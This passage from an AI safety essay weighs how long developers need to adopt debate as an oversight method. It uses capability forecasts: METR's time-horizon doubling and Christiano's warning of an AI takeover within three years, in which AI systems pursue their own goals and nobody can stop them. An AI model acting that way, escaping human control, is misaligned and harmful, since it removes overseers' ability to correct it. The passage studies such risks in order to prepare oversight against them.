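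Finally, researchers should estimate how long a developer would need to integrate the method. Kenton and colleagues list some of debate's practical drawbacks but don't estimate the time. Debate needs more training steps, makes the software more complex, and doubles the memory for the model's weights if the critic is a separate model. It also changes the product's weights, so a company would have to check that nothing else became worse. Anthropic took seven months from publishing its plans for classifiers to deploying them, even though they run outside the model. Debate training would probably take longer, while adding a single critique to an existing evaluation could take much less time.

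### How short forecasts change the answer

The time needed for integration matters more when AI advances quickly. One measure of progress is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months, they would grow by a factor of

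2^(t/3.6)

which is about 4 in seven months and 10 in a year. If the trend continued, a method that took a year to integrate would therefore have to work on models with ten times the time horizon of those available when the work began.

The trend may not continue, and it may not apply equally to the tasks debate is meant for. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, also estimated tenfold growth per year but expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress could be slower on tasks without such checks, which would leave more time to prepare oversight for them.

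Christiano's forecasts are more alarming. In the first of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. In an interview with Patel (2026) the same month, in *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. These are one expert's judgements, but he has worked on the problem for over a decade.

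Forecasts like these weaken the excuse that an unused method is meant for future systems. If dangerous systems could exist in a year, developers should already be testing the methods meant to control them. Smith and colleagues expect that, if powerful AI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models. In that case, researchers can also learn more about those systems from experiments on today's models.

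Long research projects can still be worthwhile even if superintelligence is expected soon. If the chance of it arriving stayed at one in three each year, a one-year project would have a 67% chance of finishing before it arrived, and a three-year project would have a 30% chance. By this simple measure, the three-year project would need to be a little more than twice as valuable to be equally worthwhile. Some basic research could be that valuable.

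AI systems might also finish research that people have started. Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. People would then have to decide whether to trust alignment research by systems more capable than they are. Debate is meant to solve this kind of problem.

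Demanding that developers already use debate routinely would therefore be too strict, but it is reasonable to expect them to try it on their best current models. The most useful trial would involve tasks that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of coding agents' long work logs, which developers already need to review.
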